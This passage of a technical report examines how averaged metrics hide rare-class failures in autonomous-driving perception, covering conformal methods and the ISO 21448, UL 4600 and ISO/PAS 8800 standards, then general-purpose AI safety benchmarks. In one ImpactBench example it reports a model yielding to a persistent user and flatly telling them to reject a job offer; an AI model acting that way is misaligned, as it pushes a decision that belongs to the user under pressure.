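For a safety assessment, the trouble is that macro-coverage is still an average. If 17 classes have conformal coverage of 95% and one has 5%, the mean is:

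(17 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 18 = 0.90

A 90% guarantee would allow this result even if the failing class were children. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon acknowledge this limit and recommend macro-coverage where poor results in a few classes are acceptable.

The developer can give important classes more weight. On Pl@ntNet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others. With the usual score, the standard method reached only 65.6% on this weighted average, while theirs reached 90.1%, just above the target of 90%. But extra weight protects a single class only if there is a lot of it. In the worst case, every other class has conformal coverage of 100%, and a class with weight w has:

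1 − α / w

With α at 10%, a class with half the total weight is guaranteed 80%, and a class with a tenth of the weight or less has no guarantee. To guarantee 90% for children this way, the developer would have to give them all the weight, which is the same as setting the threshold using only the data on children.

The method also lets developers choose the weights after counting the examples in each class. They can then avoid uselessly large sets by reducing the weight of a class with no examples. In a safety test, this would remove the class from the guarantee without readers noticing, so a report should list the weights and counts next to the result.

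### Overlapping groups and single inputs

Mondrian methods require groups that don't overlap, but a rainy night belongs to both "rain" and "night". Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction. Their threshold varies with the input, and a form of regression chooses an adjustment for each group. On a rainy night, the system adds the adjustments for rain and night. For every group G on a list of K groups, they prove that:

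1 − α ≤ conformal coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + K / ((n + 1) × P(G))

P(G) is the prevalence of the group. The upper limit shows how far the method might overshoot, and so how unnecessarily large the sets could become. With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, conformal coverage in a group with 10% prevalence is between 90% and 92%. For a group with 1% prevalence, the formula adds 20 points, so it gives no useful upper limit. (A version that adds some randomness hits the target exactly.)

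The guarantee also holds if the mix of listed groups changes, for instance because a fleet starts driving more at night. It does not automatically extend to overlaps between groups. Unless the developer lists rainy nights separately, rain and night could each reach 90% while rainy nights fall far short, like the cyclists in low sun in the previous section. The system must also be able to identify the groups from its input. It can check the time, but it can't determine with certainty whether a pedestrian is a child.

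Vovk proved that a useful guarantee for every possible input, which would make listing groups unnecessary, is impossible without assumptions about the data. If the same image practically never occurs twice, a method with such a guarantee must include each label in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α. With ten classes and a target of 90%, its sets would contain at least nine labels on average. This is because the calibration data contain no other copy of the image, so they can't rule out that it is an exception to every pattern in them.

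Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, tried a weaker requirement: a guarantee in every group above a certain size, listed or not. This is easy to achieve by making the overall guarantee much stricter. If sets fail on at most 0.5% of all cases, they can fail on at most 5% of the cases in any group that makes up a tenth of the total. For predictions of a number, such as a change in blood pressure, they prove that no method can do essentially better.

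With this method, guaranteeing 90% conformal coverage in every slice that makes up at least 0.1% of the data would require 99.99% coverage overall and at least 9,999 calibration examples. The prediction sets would be very large. Barber and colleagues show that more useful guarantees are possible for a restricted family of groups, such as patients similar to one another, but the developer must define that family in advance. Conformal prediction therefore can't replace the search for slices the developer hasn't listed.

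### Objects the detector misses

Applying these methods to a detector raises another problem, because a missed object has no box to which a conformal set can be attached. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) enlarges a detector's boxes so that they contain the real objects with a chosen probability. On three driving datasets, the enlarged boxes achieved 69% to 75% coverage against a target of at least 60%. These figures include only objects that the detector found, so a detector that missed every child could still have high coverage.

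Missed objects count only if the developer also calibrates the confidence threshold. *Conformal risk control*, a generalisation of conformal prediction, makes this possible by replacing the yes-or-no error with any loss between 0 and 1. For a detector, the loss can be the share of real objects in an image that it misses. The developer picks the highest confidence threshold at which:

(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

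Here n is the number of calibration images. The added 1 treats the next image as if the detector missed everything in it. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, the detector may miss an average of 19.2% of the objects in the calibration images.

The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the confidence threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount. The share of missed objects usually meets the condition, since a lower threshold only adds boxes. Errors in position or class may not meet it, because an added box can become the closest match for a real object and have a worse label than the previous match. Replacing the loss with an upper bound that never rises fixes this but makes the prediction sets larger.

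Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, combine the steps in a method called SeqCRC. It calibrates the confidence threshold first, because that determines which boxes remain, and then a margin around each box and a set of labels for it. A tester who relies on such a guarantee should check what the loss counts. Two of the losses they propose for the first step compare only the number of boxes with the number of real objects, so a box around nothing can offset a missed child. The next step partly corrects this by comparing each real object with the nearest remaining box, so a missed child far from any box would require a very wide margin.

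The average is also over images, not objects. If an image contains 19 cars and one child, missing the child adds only 5 percentage points to that image's loss. A detector could stay within a 20% limit on average loss while missing every child in such images. To get a guarantee for children, the developer would have to calibrate on images that contain them and count only children in the loss. A 1% limit would require at least 99 such images.

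### A miss budget for each kind of weather

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) applied this method separately to each kind of weather. They used an existing detector, YOLOv8x, and allowed it to miss 20% of objects. Their datasets were DAWN, which has 889 usable images of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K, which covers day and night.

On DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather, and it exceeded the allowed miss rate in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each of the four weather conditions, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in every condition. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days led to 28% to 36% of objects being missed at night, and separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the allowed limit.

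Meeting the guarantee produced many false alarms. There were 1.6 to 6.2 per image on DAWN, depending on the weather, and 43 to 117 per image on BDD100K at night. No vehicle could drive with a hundred false alarms in every image, so at night the guarantee mainly shows that this detector isn't good enough for the task.

A budget of 20% is also very loose for a safety-critical object, but a much stricter one would have been impossible to meet. The detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even when it reported boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, and no threshold can recover an object that has no box.

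Taylor and colleagues instead propose letting the developer choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a box when its probability of being a real object is at least 1 / (1 + λ). With λ at 9, it keeps every box with a probability of 10% or more. This rule minimises the total number of errors, with each miss counted as λ false alarms. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed that total by only −2% to +3%. But the rule could allow a high miss rate in fog if the rest of the data made up for it, so the researchers plan to add a miss limit for each condition.

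### What exchangeability requires

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. In the example with 99 calibration objects, exchangeability makes the new object's score equally likely to take each of the 100 positions.

The weather study met the condition by design because it randomly split the images in each weather category into calibration and test halves. The miss rates stayed within the budget, as expected, so the false alarms are more informative. The study doesn't show that a threshold calibrated on one foggy morning would work on the next. Ries and colleagues tested a detector on a dataset from a different source than its training data, but they appear to have recalibrated it on that dataset first, so their result supports recalibrating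 in new conditions rather than reusing an old calibration.

A vehicle in use can break exchangeability in several ways:

- **Conditions persist.** Fog can last for an entire drive, so the next image isn't a random draw from a collection in which fog is rare. Separate thresholds help only if the vehicle can recognise the condition. Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably pick out fog.
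- **The surroundings change.** Children in winter coats may be harder to detect than the children in a summer calibration set. A guarantee for the class "child" survives a change in how many children there are, but not a change in how they look.
- **Examples repeat.** Frames of the same child are no more independent here than in an ordinary test, so a calibration set can be much smaller than it looks.
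- **The software changes.** A retrained detector assigns different confidence scores, so the old thresholds no longer carry a guarantee.

The damage depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones. Suppose a classifier has a guaranteed error rate of 10%, but a tenth of the objects it classifies are of a kind absent from the calibration data. If its sets are wrong for all of them, the overall error rate could rise to 0.9 × 10% + 10%, or 19%. More general bounds exist for such changes, but they depend on a measure of how much the conditions differ, and its value is unknown in practice.

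A developer can at least test the assumption by calibrating on earlier drives and measuring the miss rate on later ones, without dividing any drive between the two sets. Splitting frames at random would put frames from the same drive in both sets and make the guarantee look more reliable than it is on a new drive.

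## What ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

The three standards that deal most directly with perception failures require the developer to argue that the vehicle is safe enough and to support the argument with evidence. They don't specify how many wheelchair users a test must include or what share of them a detector may miss.

| Standard | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
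| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken down, at every level of driving automation | First edition (June 2022), with a second in preparation |
| UL 4600 | The safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Third edition (March 2023) |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety-related AI in road vehicles | First edition (December 2024), marked for revision |

### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

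ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, but a detector can miss an overturned trailer even when every part of the system works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers these failures and describes them as particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO began a working draft of the next edition in July 2026.

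ISO 21448 distinguishes a weakness in the system, called a functional insufficiency, from the situation that exposes it, called a triggering condition. A detector that has not learned to recognize overturned trailers has a functional insufficiency, and a trailer on its side in the lane is a triggering condition.

An insufficiency can also lie in the specification. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. Uber's crash in Tempe fits this description, because engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and more training images would not have fixed that.

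Under ISO 21448, a developer works through roughly these steps:

1. Identify the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
3. Change the design, or restrict where and when the system operates, if its response isn't acceptable.
4. Test known scenarios, checking sensing, planning and vehicle control separately and then together.
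5. Estimate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios.
6. Decide whether to release the system, and monitor it afterwards.

Steps 4 and 5 reflect the standard's division of scenarios into four areas, based on whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Listing and testing a slice turns an unknown scenario into a known one. If the test reveals a problem, the developer can make the scenario safe with a repair or a restriction on driving. For scenarios that stay unknown, the developer needs other evidence, such as a random sample of real driving or an estimate of how often new types of object appear.

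ISO 21448 covers more than the detector. Its scope includes remote assistance that could lead to a hazard, so it would cover the wrong answer that a remote assistant gave a Waymo vehicle in Austin.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable

The developer also chooses the acceptance criterion, which can be qualitative or quantitative. One example in the ISO draft is a rate of one accident per X km, derived from traffic statistics. Such a rate can hide a rare class. Suppose the criterion is at most one injury crash per million kilometres. Over that distance, a vehicle encounters ten wheelchair users, detects none of them and hits 1% of them, which adds 0.1 injury crashes to the 0.8 from all other causes. The total is 0.9, so the vehicle meets the criterion.

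However, the standard also requires the absence of unreasonable risk from every hazard, so a good total isn't enough. How much this protects wheelchair users depends on how finely the developer divides the hazards. A developer who defines the hazard as "fails to brake for a pedestrian" could estimate its risk from all pedestrians together, but one who lists "wheelchair user in the lane" as a separate triggering condition has to evaluate the system's response to it. Broad hazards can therefore hide wheelchair users in the safety analysis, as merged labels do in the dataset.

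ISO 21448 takes its definition of unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts". A developer would therefore struggle to defend a system that misses every wheelchair user by arguing that such users are rare, though someone must first measure how often the system misses them.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that ISO 21448 acknowledges possible gaps in the specification but assumes that developers can make it complete enough before release. That assumption is doubtful if the tail of rare events is as heavy as in Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise.

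ISO 21448 also leaves the choice of test methods open. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) found in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that the standard's 2019 predecessor listed aspects of perception to consider in testing but left the tests themselves to the developer. The 2022 edition includes long annexes on testing as guidance, not requirements.

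### UL 4600: a standard for the safety case

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Standards catalogues still listed the third edition as current in mid-2026.

UL 4600's central requirement is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman, the lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*: "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." Underwriters Laboratories says the standard does not set pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk.

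Most of UL 4600's nearly 300 pages are lists of things a developer might forget, called prompt elements. Each is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. One concerns black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road, debris that both a detector and an annotator could overlook.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects developers to add whatever their own operational design domain (ODD) requires. The scope also includes biased or incomplete test data, changes in the types of object on the road, and scenes such as a fire with a crowd in the street.

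A developer can exclude a listed condition from the ODD instead of making the vehicle handle it, but UL 4600 then requires an argument that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In the standard's example, a developer excludes snow but still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. The developer argues in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that snow is so rare in that location that the added risk from these stops is acceptable.

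This rule is useful for rare objects because a developer can't avoid accounting for wheelchair users by declaring them outside the ODD. They will still cross the road, and the safety case has to explain what the vehicle will do. The weak point is the argument from infrequency, which is reasonable for occasional stops in the snow, but which a developer could also use to accept a high miss rate for any group the vehicle seldom meets.

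The draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed required at least a false negative rate (the miss rate) and a false positive rate as evidence of acceptable perception performance. On its own, that prompt would allow one rate of each kind for all objects combined, so whether a rare class is assessed separately depends on the prompts about particular objects and road users.

An independent assessor then reviews the safety case. The assessor can be an employee of the developer, but Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside one. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that this assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while the development team assesses its technical substance. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case, so the public can't check which slices it covers.

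### Safety performance indicators after release

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which show the developer when part of the safety case is wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. For example, a camera's miss rate becomes an SPI when the developer sets a limit for it and names the claim that would be false if the camera exceeded that limit. A 1% miss rate alone isn't an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives.

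Suppose Waymo's safety case had claimed that its vehicles stay stopped for school buses with flashing lights, with a threshold of zero violations. The first known violation, on 22 September 2025, would have falsified the claim. The company would then have had to find the flaw in its argument as well as fix the software.

When the permitted rate of an event is low, one incident may not be enough to tell whether a fleet exceeds it. Koopman and Kane use the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A fleet that exactly met this budget would have a 9.5% chance of at least one incident in its first 10 million km, but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. A single incident in that distance is therefore a reason to investigate, and a second is strong evidence that the claim to meet the budget is false.

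Like any other average, a safety performance indicator (SPI) can hide poor performance on a rare slice. Wheelchair users therefore need a separate SPI, based on the number of encounters with them and a second record that shows which users the system missed.

Another problem is that published examples of SPIs often don't explain how the indicators contribute to safety, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Volkswagen group engineers and academic colleagues. The paper proposes making that reasoning explicit and adding "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the SPIs perform as expected. For example, if a fleet normally records 50 disagreements a month between camera and lidar about whether someone is in the road, a month with none probably means the monitoring has failed.

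### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the AI and its data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", requires less formal agreement than a full ISO standard. The document explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. It therefore sets out principles for a safety argument specific to each project. ISO has already marked it for revision.

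Several requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 apply directly to rare objects. Hawkins (2025) lists many of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, the British standards body. The developer has to define the input space, meaning the range of situations and sensor data the AI must handle. The developer also has to analyse the dataset for insufficiencies that could lead to a safety violation. Having only 49 boxes of ambulances would be an obvious one. The developer then has to find the causes of these insufficiencies and specify how to prevent or mitigate them.

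The most useful requirement applies when the AI meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space. Its developers must identify this and report it to the team responsible for the wider system. If a detector finds children reliably only up to 25 metres away, for example, the system's engineers can lower the vehicle's speed near schools or rely more on another sensor. If they received only an overall score, they wouldn't know that they had to do anything.

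This requirement works only if the developers measure the right parts of the input space. If they divide that space only by weather, light and road type, a detector could pass in every category and still miss most wheelchair users, and the developers would see no failure to report.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe how engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm would apply the data requirements. They say a dataset specification can set a minimum number of unique objects, so that a developer cannot count one stroller 40 times. They also warn that the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets include the same places in their training and test data. They cite research on automated mapping in which scores fell significantly when the training and test data came from different places.

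One of their recommendations, splitting a dataset so that each label has the same proportion in the training and test sets, suits common classes better than rare ones. If a dataset contains 50 wheelchair users and a fifth of the data is used for testing, the test set will include only ten of them. Even if the detector finds all ten, its miss rate could be as high as 26%, by the formula for a test with no misses.

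### The BSI example: from three requirements to one score

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York and a member of the relevant BSI committee, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a detector for traffic signs. The example begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives three safety requirements for the detector:

- It must detect stop signs in the correct location in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
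- It must avoid false stop signs. The wording is ambiguous, but it appears to allow them in at most 1% of frames without a stop sign.
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These are good requirements because each one relates to something the vehicle has to do. The first has a weakness, though, because it counts frames instead of signs. A detector could miss one stop sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears and still meet the 95% limit.

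Hawkins then replaces all three with a single requirement that the detector's mAP for stop signs be at least 0.90. With only one class, mAP is the AP for that class. A detector can meet this requirement and still violate the original three. By the simple AP formula used earlier, a detector that finds 90% of stop signs and raises no false alarms scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the first of the original requirements allows.

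False alarms can also exceed their limit while AP stays high. In a test with 1,000 stop signs and 1,000 frames without one, a detector might find every sign but report a false one in 20 of the empty frames. That is a 2% false-alarm rate, twice the permitted 1%. AP would be 0.92 even if all 20 false alarms had higher confidence than every correct detection.

Hawkins acknowledges that a developer must justify the mAP limit against all three requirements, but describes how to do this only for the position requirement. Raising the limit to 0.95 would ensure that the detector can find 95% of the signs at some confidence threshold, but not necessarily at the one in use. Keeping the three original limits and testing the detector against each one separately would be simpler.

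The example sets no performance limit for the other signs. If a developer applied the 0.90 limit to the mean over all 43 classes in the dataset, a detector could score zero on four classes and still pass by scoring perfectly on the other 39 (39 / 43 = 0.907).

### Balancing the data by merging signs

The example requires an equal number of samples for each sign in the British regulations. Some signs that warn of particular kinds of wildlife have too few images, so the developers merge them into one class.

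This balances the classes, but it doesn't add images of the rare signs. Suppose the merged class has 1,200 images, 1,100 of deer signs and 100 of signs showing other animals. A detector that finds every deer sign and none of the others would still have 92% recall. As with children and adults, needing the same response to every sign is not enough to justify merging the results.

The images also come from Germany. The developers remove signs that don't apply in the UK, but the example doesn't mention looking for British signs that are missing because they never appear on German roads. To find them, a tester would have to count the images of each sign listed in the regulations.

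### More combinations than images

The detector must reach the required mAP over a range of conditions, and the data must include every viable combination of them. The example lists six features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | 4 |
| Fog | 4 |
| Glare angle | 4 |
| Ambient light | 3 |
| How much of the sign is hidden | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | 3 |

These levels allow up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Across the 43 classes, that makes up to 74,304 cells, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images.

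The requirement covers only viable combinations, because some can't occur. If half were viable, the 37,152 remaining cells would have an average of 1.4 images each. One image per cell would satisfy the requirement but provide almost no evidence about performance. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one cell is at most 5%, a tester needs 59 independent images with no misses. Testing all the viable cells this way would take about 2.2 million images.

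The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. This can fill the cells, but an altered copy of an existing image still shows the same sign in the same place, so it is not an independent example. The synthetic images also test the detector on simulated rain, which may be easier or harder than real rain.

It would be more realistic to require coverage of every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with a half-hidden sign. The six features have 183 of these pairs. If 1,209 test images of one class were spread evenly over the levels, each pair would have at least 75, more than the 59 needed. Problems that appear only when three conditions combine could still go unnoticed, so experts would have to choose some three-way combinations by hand.

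### What the example does well

The example already includes this kind of expert choice. People who had no part in development create a separate verification dataset and add images from the extremes of each range. Experts then add combinations that have troubled human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. Hawkins advises against balancing the verification data in the same way as the training data. A dataset built this way is a much better test than a random fifth of the same recordings, in which hard cases would be as rare as in the original data.

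The developers also add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images until the detector fails. The chosen model stays above the mAP limit up to a haze level of 0.5. This result can support a restriction on the ODD, and Hawkins suggests a limit on fog as one possible response to the verification findings. To apply such a limit, the developers would still have to work out what visibility in metres corresponds to a haze level of 0.5.

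Hawkins describes the example as a single pass through a process that developers would normally repeat many times. It uses a simplified list of conditions and doesn't address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished safety case. The problems with the mAP limit and the merged signs come from choices in the example, not from the specification. These choices still matter because developers may well copy a worked example from a standards body.

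### Whether a developer could comply while a rare class fails

A developer could follow any of the three standards in good faith and still release a detector that fails on a rare class.

| Standard | What protects a rare class | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Risk from every hazard must be reasonable | The developer never lists the class as a triggering condition, or assesses it together with common ones |
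| UL 4600 | Prompts cover unusual objects, and exclusions need an argument | The evidence is an overall miss rate, or the argument treats the class as too rare to matter |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers must report where the AI falls short | The input space doesn't list the class separately |

The standards also differ in how they combine risks. Koopman and Widen explain that the car industry usually assesses each hazard on its own, while UL 4600 addresses the overall risk and highly recommends adding up the individual risks. Assessing hazards separately protects a rare class that is listed separately, but it can miss the combined effect of many small hazards. If 1,000 hazards each contribute 1% of the tolerable risk, the total is ten times the tolerable level. Adding up the risks would reveal this but could hide a group for which the system performs poorly, so a developer should use both methods.

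The standards committees would probably reply that a safety case with such a gap doesn't comply, because the developer has to justify the test coverage. A developer who reports only an average hasn't shown that the vehicle is safe throughout its ODD. The committees could add that a fixed list of classes and limits would soon be out of date, and that developers would concentrate on whatever was on it, as researchers do with the ten classes in nuScenes. A delivery robot and a motorway lorry also need different lists.

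I find this reply convincing as a reason not to put numbers in the standards.

But it relies heavily on the assessor, who may work for the developer and mainly checks that the argument is complete and traceable. An assessor can trace every claim to a test report and still not notice that the report includes no wheelchair users. To catch this, the assessor has to compare the developer's slices with an independent list and ask for each slice's miss rate, limit and number of separate people or objects.

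Better evidence can't settle whether a low total risk can justify a high risk for one group. UL 4600 leaves ethical issues, including what risk is acceptable, outside its scope. Koopman and Widen argue that definitions of safety should include ethical and legal constraints as well as net risk. They point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration. Even so, a citywide incident rate would not show how much of the risk falls on the people who live there.

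## Safety scores of general-purpose AI models

Chatbots and AI agents pose the same testing problem as road vehicles, but on a larger scale and with less agreement about what to test. Developers often send a model a set of test prompts and report the share of acceptable responses. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in 1,000 test prompts is:

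1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses would nearly always get a perfect safety score, but it would give about 10,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 prompts with no failures.

All 10,000 failures could also affect one small group. If 0.1% of uses are in a particular language, and the model fails in 1% of those and nowhere else, its overall failure rate is still 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include about one in that language. A test of 300 prompts in that language would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

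### How AILuminate turns 12,000 responses into a grade

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm, with 1,000 confidential prompts for each. Several language models jointly classify each response as violating or acceptable. The overall score is the share of violating responses among all 12,000, which determines the grade:

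| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

The reference combines the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A system can get "Excellent" with 12 violating responses, even if all 12 concern suicide and self-harm. That would be 1.2% of the responses for that hazard. The other grades leave more room. In this invented example, the reference violates the rules on 2% of prompts in every hazard:

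| System | Violations on suicide and self-harm | Violations on each other hazard | Total | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 120 of 12,000 | Very Good |
| Y | 120 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 120 of 12,000 | Very Good |

AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, and Y would get "Poor" for suicide and self-harm. But Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for non-technical people deciding whether to release or buy a system, and these readers may not check the hazard grades.

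The hazard grades also need careful interpretation. If 10% of the reference's responses on a hazard are violating, a system with 5% still gets "Very Good". A system with one violation in 1,000 prompts gets "Excellent", although its true rate could be as high as 0.47% at 95% confidence.

Some hazard categories also combine very different risks. "Specialised advice" covers elections, finance, health and law. The graders check for a disclaimer or refusal but don't judge accuracy, so a chatbot could pass after recommending a dangerous dose of medicine if it added a disclaimer.

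Language models have no agreed set of classes comparable to the physical objects in road testing, although road testers may also disagree about some cases, such as whether a mobility scooter is a wheelchair. A response can belong to two hazards at once, or to a different hazard from its prompt. AILuminate counts each response under its prompt's hazard, so if a model replied to a defamation prompt by helping with fraud, the response would count as a defamation failure.

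### ImpactBench and the choice of weights

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) groups model behaviour by its likely effect on the user. It combines 26 benchmarks into 809 criteria; 460 describe helpful behaviour and 349 describe harmful behaviour. One language model plays the user in conversations of up to six turns, and another judges whether the behaviour occurred. Each of the ten models tested took part in 4,854 conversations.

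The table gives the average pass rates for some of the 14 subareas.

| Subarea | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The physical health results show why the two columns should stay separate. Models usually gave useful health information, but in about two thirds of the conversations that tested for harmful behaviour, they showed it, for example by offering a diagnosis or recommending medication without a clinician. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the simulated users deliberately pushed the models towards failure.

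The main score is a micro-average over conversations, so benchmarks with more criteria count for more. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply 52% of the criteria for harmful behaviour, while the benchmark on emotional dependence supplies 3.4%. Giving every benchmark equal weight moves GPT-5.6 Luna from second to fourth at avoiding harm. Neither weighting is correct, because neither reflects how often the behaviours occur in use or how much harm they do.

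Average scores can also hide problems with particular age groups. Models did better on average with simulated teenagers than with adults, but worse on some criteria that matter for teenagers. For example, they were less likely to suggest small steps that the user could try independently. The difference was 26.7 percentage points, but this amounts to only eight conversations, since each criterion was tested in 30 conversations per age group.

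The project also proposes an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. The example label on the website, MIT Media Lab's *ImpactBench*, gives an unnamed "Model 2" an overall C, although every category shown has a C+ or a B, so a reader can't work out the overall grade from those categories.

### Languages and longer conversations

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. MLCommons publishes AILuminate results for English and French. Failures in languages that a benchmark doesn't test don't affect its score.

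Long conversations are another slice that a single score can hide. AILuminate tests one prompt and one response at a time. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and replies were independent, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one dangerous reply. Replies are unlikely to be independent, because a model often builds on what it has already written.

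Whether a model fails can depend on how persistent the user is. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help with a job offer. The model first set out the trade-offs, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user objected, it went back to discussing the trade-offs. A tester who read only the first or last reply would have missed the failure.

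### Suicide and psychosis in ChatGPT conversations

There are few figures on how often dangerous topics come up in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some for October 2025, along with compliance rates for an updated GPT-5 model. Compliance is the share of responses that met OpenAI's guidelines in a set of difficult test conversations.

| Signs in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Compliance before the update | After |
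|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

(The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs, and the test for the second row covers mental health more broadly.)

At these rates, 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and 70,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. But even if the model handled every message about psychosis or mania badly, its overall failure rate would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 messages would probably contain no such messages, so OpenAI built separate tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations each.

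OpenAI warns against applying the 9% failure rate to the 150,000 people, because it chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures. For real use, it estimates that the update reduced non-compliant responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The remaining failure rate can't be calculated from this reduction alone, because a drop from 10% to 3.5% and a drop from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions.

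Compliance also depends on who judges it. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The 91% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's guidelines, and some clinicians would probably reject responses that passed.

### Graders that err more often than the model

In road tests, people can usually check every bounding box of a rare class. When developers have millions of chatbot responses to check, they rely on another model to grade them, and its errors can far outnumber the actual failures.

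Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 responses, and a grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. Among a million responses, the grader catches 9 of the 10 failures and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The measured failure rate is therefore about 1%, roughly a thousand times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare.

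Analysts can correct for this if they know the grader's sensitivity, meaning the share of failures it catches, and its false-alarm rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

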